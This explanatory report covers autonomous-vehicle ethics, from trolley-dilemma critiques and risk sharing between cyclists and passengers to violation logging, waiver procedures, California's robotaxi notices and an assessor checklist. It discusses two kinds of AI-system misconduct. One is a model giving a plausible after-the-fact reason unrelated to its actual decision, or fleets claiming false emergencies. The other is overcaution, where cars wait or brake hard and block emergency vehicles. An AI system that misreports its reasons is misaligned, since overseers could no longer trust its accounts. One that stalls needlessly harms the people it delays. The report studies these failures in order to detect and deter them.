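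### The case against collision dilemmas

Critics usually compare these dilemmas to trolley cases, which derive from Foot's example of a runaway trolley whose driver can steer it away from five workers and towards one. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that technical limits put the assumptions behind such cases in tension. A car slow enough to control its path can probably stop, and one moving too fast to stop may not have enough control to choose whom it hits. He also thinks disagreement about values calls for a political answer, whereas a trolley case seems to require a moral one.

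The philosophers Nyholm and Smids object that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. In real traffic, it may be uncertain whether a pedestrian will jump clear or how many people are in the next vehicle. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by De Freitas and colleagues, calls the arguments too contrived to be of practical use and says they should not inform engineering or policy. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing instead whether cars show common sense in new driving situations. Prakken likewise expects nearly all the situations a car meets to be legally mundane.

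*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) goes further and argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to a real dilemma. The argument rests on how little the car knows and on the physics of tyres. A tyre has limited grip, and any grip used for steering is unavailable for braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h, 10 metres from a pedestrian, and its tyres can provide 8 m/s² of acceleration in total. If it only brakes, it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If it uses 5 m/s² to steer, about 6.2 m/s² is left for braking, so after the same distance it is still travelling at 36 km/h.

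This is a good reason to brake when the car has little information about what lies to either side, but "always" seems too strong. A passenger with a seat belt and an airbag may well be safer hitting a wall at 36 km/h than a pedestrian hit by a car at 29 km/h. If the car's sensors show that the wall is the only thing beside it, steering might reduce the total risk.

### What thought experiments can isolate

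Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases would matter even if no car ever faced one. He compares them to the ideal gas law in physics. No real gas is ideal, but the law describes roughly how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Similarly, an artificial case can show whether one factor makes a moral difference by holding everything else fixed.

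De Freitas and colleagues say that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Keeling uses the case of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement to test the idea that only the amount of harm matters. A car could brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Most people would presumably think the car is allowed to brake, which supports Foot's distinction between killing and failing to save. De Freitas and colleagues could accept this and still treat avoiding harm as the *main* goal, so the example refutes only the claim that nothing else matters.

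Keeling has a similar answer to the objection about risk. A car that weighs uncertain outcomes still needs a measure of how bad each one is, and trolley cases help to determine what that measure should include. Uncertainty adds the problem of how to combine the outcomes.

However, he concedes to the critics that algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs, such as Leben's, assume knowledge a car won't have and don't fit the way engineers build driving software. He wants philosophers to explain what makes an action right and engineers to work out, with others, how a car should decide. Even then, a thought experiment may show that killing is worse than letting die without showing how much worse. Planning software needs a value for how much extra risk to the crowd would justify a given risk to the motorcyclist, and intuitions about cases where death is certain don't provide one.

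### Between a cyclist and a lorry

Ordinary driving requires such numbers all the time. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) argues that cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone designed them to, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the question of how to distribute it.

Imagine a car passing a cyclist on a wide road while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car has three metres of free space to divide between the two sides, and the law requires at least 1.5 metres beside the cyclist. The figures below are invented and show deaths per 100 million such passes.

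| Gap to cyclist | Gap to lorry | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1.8 m | 1.2 m | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2.1 m | 0.9 m | 1 | 6 | 7 |

All three positions are lawful, so the traffic rules don't settle the choice. Putting passengers first leads to the top row, minimising deaths or protecting whoever faces the highest risk leads to the middle row, and putting bystanders first leads to the bottom row. The same principles conflict in the wall case, but here nobody's death has to be certain and the car has plenty of time.

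The everyday choice may also matter more than the collision dilemma. If a fleet makes a billion such passes a year, moving from the top row to the middle row would save 40 lives. If it also has 100 collisions like the wall case, steering slightly towards the wall instead of braking in lane would save about ten. Both totals are calculated from invented risk figures.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, which will often be best. Waiting still affects who bears the risk, because braking sharply exposes the car's passengers and the people behind to a rear-end collision. Passing always carries some risk, so a car that waited until there was none would never pass anyone.

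In a representative German survey for *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, participants preferred manoeuvres that differed significantly from those that would merely avoid collisions. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a lane-position study whose researchers concluded that people would accept a higher chance of a collision, even for themselves, if fewer people would be involved. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries where in its lane a car should drive, and found very similar preferences across countries. International agreement may therefore be easier to reach on everyday risk than the Moral Machine suggested. These were hypothetical choices made on a screen, and they can't show that the preferred distribution of risk is fair.

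The cyclist example partly supports both sides of the dispute. The critics are right that most of the effort belongs in ordinary driving, where Himmelreich also wants ethicists to look. But careful driving doesn't remove the conflict between passengers and bystanders, because somebody still has to decide how much room each group gets, and that decision implies a weighting of their lives. In the table, moving from the middle row to the top one spares one passenger and kills five more cyclists, so it makes sense only if a passenger's life counts more than five times as much as a cyclist's. A manufacturer may never have written that ratio down, but an inspector could work it out from the car's recorded gaps and reliable risk estimates.

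## Recording, reviewing and penalising violations

Recorded gaps can show how a manufacturer's cars distribute risk over thousands of passes, but they are little help in judging a single violation. Suppose two robotaxis each cross a solid line as an ambulance comes up behind, in a place where the traffic code has no exception for making way. The first detects the siren and moves over, while the second misreads the line as dashed and is changing lanes for an unrelated reason. The two manoeuvres look the same on a bystander's video, but the first may be a justified violation, while the second is a fault even though it also makes way for the ambulance.

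### What the vehicle has to record

To tell the two cars apart, an investigator needs a log that each car wrote as it acted, with five entries:

- **The facts the car believed**, such as an ambulance 30 metres behind, a solid line and an empty opposite lane, with its confidence in each.
- **The rules it took to apply**, and which version of the encoded rules it was using.
- **The exception or priority it relied on**, or a statement that it found no exception and accepted a breach.
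- **The alternatives it rejected**, such as staying put or pulling onto the verge, with their scores.
- **Any human advice**, including the question, the answer, and what the adviser could see.

The investigator can check for possible faults in order. If there was no ambulance, perception failed. Checking this requires the raw sensor data as well as the list of facts, because a car that wrongly detected an ambulance will have logged one. If the facts were right but the car relied on an exception that is not in the code, the encoding is wrong. If the car rejected a lawful path that would have let the ambulance through, the planner is at fault. If a remote worker gave a wrong answer, as happened with the school bus in Austin, the operator shares the blame. The violation is a good candidate for justification only if the investigator finds none of these faults.

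A reason supplied afterwards is much weaker evidence than one recorded at the time. A language model asked the next day why a car crossed the line might give a plausible answer that had nothing to do with the decision. If the stated reason was an ambulance, investigators can test it by rerunning the same software on the recorded scene with the ambulance removed. If the car still crosses, the ambulance was not the reason. This test matters most for trained planners without explicit rules, because a monitor running beside such a planner can log which rules applied but not why the planner acted.

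### Detecting, checking, then waiving or sanctioning

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a procedure for reviewing violations. The reviewer opens a file for every observed event, recording which agent acted, what it did and when, the context, the evidence, the agent's account of what happened, and any argument in its defence.

The reviewer first works out which rules applied in that context, resolving any conflicts between them, and whether the agent broke one. If it did not, the file closes as "compliant". If it did, the reviewer looks for a justification, meaning a reason why the agent should not face a sanction. At a minimum, a valid justification has to be relevant to the breach, consistent with the agent's account, and free of contradiction by reliable evidence. The reviewer waives or reduces the sanction for event $e$ when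 four conditions hold:

$$\text{Waive}(e) \iff B_e \neq \emptyset \,\wedge\, \text{reason}(e) = \text{justification} \,\wedge\, \text{Validated}(e) \,\wedge\, \text{Permitted}(P, e, B_e)$$

$B_e$ is the set of rules that the agent broke, so the first condition requires a breach. $P$ is the enforcement policy, which determines the kinds of justification that can lead to a waiver.

Slavkovik and colleagues describe two driverless taxis that speed in a 50 km/h zone. The first speeds to arrive sooner, on an empty, dry road with good visibility. The limit still applies. Saving time explains the violation but does not justify it, even in these conditions. The reviewer classifies the case as "direct disobedience", imposes the fine, and may use the case to improve monitoring.

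The second taxi commits the same breach, but the justification given is a passenger's medical emergency. The reviewer might check this claim against a call to remote staff, a change of destination to a hospital, and the hospital's record of the passenger's arrival. If nothing reliable contradicts the claim and the policy accepts medical emergencies, the reviewer closes the file as "breached, waived" and waives or reduces the fine. If the cabin recording shows a healthy passenger complaining about a missed train, the reviewer treats the second taxi like the first.

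The second case is a justified violation because the limit still applied, although the procedure labels it a "norm exception". If necessity sets the limit aside, as it does in Prakken's account of Dutch law, the reviewer would find no breach and have nothing to waive.

### Why a waived breach stays on record

Slavkovik and colleagues keep the rules separate from the enforcement policy. A waiver is a decision under the policy, so it doesn't change the speed limit or the fact that the taxi broke it. The next taxi must still keep to 50 km/h or have a justification for exceeding it.

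If the breach stays visible in the record, a reviewer can reclassify the case when later evidence shows that the passenger was not ill, and the file will show the change. An inspector can also count the waivers. One medical emergency is believable, but a fleet that claimed 400 in a month when hospitals could confirm only a dozen would have to explain the discrepancy.

Repeated waivers in similar cases may also be a reason to write a new exception, as Bench-Capon and Modgil's account of rules would suggest. The procedure does not provide for this directly, because it sends cases to the people who revise the rules only when the agent broke a rule openly, as a protest, and was ready to accept the sanction. A traffic regulator that adopted the procedure should send them repeated waivers too.

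### Weak points in the procedure

The minimum test requires only that reliable evidence does not contradict the justification. If a taxi recorded nothing in its cabin, the company could claim a medical emergency without any evidence to contradict it. The enforcement policy should therefore require positive evidence, because otherwise companies will benefit from recording less.

An honest mistake can be classed as direct disobedience. Suppose a car speeds up to clear the way for an ambulance, but the siren was on another car's radio. Its justification fails because the evidence contradicts it. Direct disobedience covers any violation that fits no other category, so the mistaken car is grouped with a taxi that broke the rule because it was in a hurry, unless somebody reclassifies the mistaken car's claim as an excuse. An excuse means that the agent could not help breaking the rule, and a valid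 one usually earns a milder response. Singh and Singh's subjective test, which is based on what the car judged to be true, would separate the two cars more reliably.

Nobody has tested the design empirically. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more than conceptual analysis did. But that analysis doesn't show how often two reviewers would agree on the same file, or how many false justifications would get through. They also assume that the reviewer is infallible, and leave appeals to future work.

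### California's notices

Until 1 July 2026, Californian police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because a citation had to go to a licensed person. Since then, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) has let an officer who sees an alleged violation issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulation *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged and enter the alleged violation, date, time, place and number plate, but none of these entries explains why the car drove as it did.

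The Act sets no fine for a notice. A DMV spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*) that the department reviews each incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what remediation, if any, is required. The department may restrict or suspend a company's permit if the company cannot correct the problem or keeps breaking the rules.

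Two other duties in the California Legislature's Act began on the same day. The company must connect emergency officials who telephone it, or use the car's voice link, to a remote human operator within 30 seconds. That operator must be able to immobilise the car, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. Officials can also send a message marking out an emergency area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Because this deadline applies only to the company's instruction, a company could meet it while one of its cars was still blocking an ambulance.

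The records that California requires would not be enough to review a justification for a violation. Cars must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter, and the data must be kept for three years. Neither speeding taxi crashed, so this rule would not require any of their data to be kept. After a notice, the California DMV may ask for more, including steering and braking commands and camera footage marked with the objects the car was tracking. These records would show much of how the car interpreted its surroundings and what it did. The regulation doesn't mention the rules the car applied, the exception it relied on or the paths it rejected. The department can ask for a full description of an incident and its contributing factors, but a company that never logged the reasons for its car's actions would have to reconstruct them.

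### Can a company plead an exception?

The Californian Act preserves a manufacturer's right to contest the "nature or occurrence" of an alleged violation. A company can clearly argue that its car never crossed the line. It is less clear whether "nature" also covers the argument that the car crossed for a good reason, because the Act does not mention justification. The DMV has enough discretion to accept such an argument, but no provision on notices requires it to rule on it. A company that loses its testing permit, or has it restricted, can demand a hearing.

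The exception in the testing regulations applies to the car's design. To get a driverless testing permit, a manufacturer must certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety of the vehicle's occupants and/or others". This might cover speeding to get a sick passenger to hospital, but would not cover speeding to save time. Read literally, "and/or" would also cover mounting the pavement to save a passenger, even if this endangered a pedestrian. The clause does not rank passengers' safety against other people's, whereas Germany's ordinance forbids putting passengers first.

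California's newest penalties leave more room for a defence. The governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. In October, *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) described it as a penalty for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) is narrower, because the 30 minutes start only when an official asks the company to send a technician. If nobody made that request, a car could block a street for an hour without penalty under this provision. Once the 30 minutes have passed, a city or county can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle. It can also seek up to $5,000 each time a company breaks its duties to send technicians. These provisions take effect on 1 July 2028.

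A court setting these penalties must consider any relevant mitigating circumstances, and may consider causes beyond the manufacturer's reasonable control. The same law requires remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the car's connection. In Slavkovik and colleagues' terms, telecommunications failures and causes beyond the manufacturer's control are both excuses. A justification, such as a car blocking a fire engine to avoid hitting a pedestrian, would have to count as a mitigating circumstance.

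Texas has focused on who may operate a robotaxi fleet. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state's new rules will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. The article mentions no procedure for defending an individual violation.

The federal demand of July 2026 also concerned fleets. KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported that NHTSA wanted changes by the end of that month. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the view that a vehicle which "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Neither report mentions an exception. NHTSA deals with unsafe vehicles through investigations and recalls, so a good reason for one violation would help a company only as evidence that its design was sound.

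### What penalties teach

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator detects one in a hundred violations and fines the company $500 for each one it detects, whatever the reason. Each violation then costs the company $5 on average. If waiting costs nothing, the company has a financial reason to program its cars to wait rather than cross a line to let an ambulance pass, even though waiting delays the patient's care.

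Waiving fines too easily has the opposite effect. If speeding saves the company $1 a trip, the average fine of $5 is enough to deter it. But if reviewers accept nine out of ten false claims of an emergency, the average fine falls to 50 cents and speeding becomes profitable. Even honest claims need checking, because a reviewer who accepted every claim from the car in the earlier red-light example would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

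A regulator can reduce both problems by requiring the company to provide the evidence, since the company decides what its cars record. A missing log entry should count against the company's claim, and fabricating a reason for a breach should carry a heavier penalty than the breach itself. An honest mistake that the company reports and corrects could carry a lighter penalty.

Regulators also need to measure overcaution, which rarely leads to a traffic ticket. California's DMV now requires monthly reports from driverless test fleets on cars that become immobilised, including how long each stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Testing companies must also report hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. The report must state what kind of object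 the system perceived, and the options include "no recognized object". A rise in hard braking for no recognised object after a new penalty took effect would suggest that the penalty had made the cars more cautious, though a software fault could also cause it.

It is too early to know how companies will respond to the notices. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, the engineering professor Ahmed Banafa expects the notices to force companies to do better. Dave Cortese, the state senator who wrote SB 1246, thought the new rules might not change much in the short term.

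### A checklist for an assessor

The first eight questions concern a single violation and the last three concern the fleet.

| Question | Evidence to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did a rule apply, and did the car break it? | The traffic code in force that day; position and speed records | The log cites an exception that is not in the code |
| Were the facts as the car believed? | Raw sensor data; ambulance dispatch records | The car logged a siren, but no ambulance was nearby |
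| Did the car record its reason at the time? | Timestamps in storage that nobody can alter | The reason first appears after the police notice |
| Did that reason cause the manoeuvre? | A rerun of the same software with the reason removed | The car still breaks the rule |
| Was there a lawful way to achieve the same thing? | Rejected paths and their scores; measurements of the road | An obvious lawful path is missing from the list |
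| Whom did the violation endanger? | Speeds and distances of everyone nearby; the car's risk estimates | The car estimated risk only for its passengers |
| What did any human adviser know? | The question, the images sent, the answer and the delay | The adviser had one blurred image and answered "no" |
| Did the breach end when the reason did? | Speed record compared with the time of the emergency | The taxi kept speeding after it left the hospital |
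| How often does the fleet give this reason? | All claims, including waived ones, against confirmed emergencies | Claims far outnumber confirmed emergencies |
| Does the fleet also fail by waiting? | Immobilisation and hard-braking reports; complaints from emergency crews | Few violations but many blocked streets |
| Did the company fix the faults it found? | Software change records; reruns of old cases on the new version | The same violation happens again after the update |
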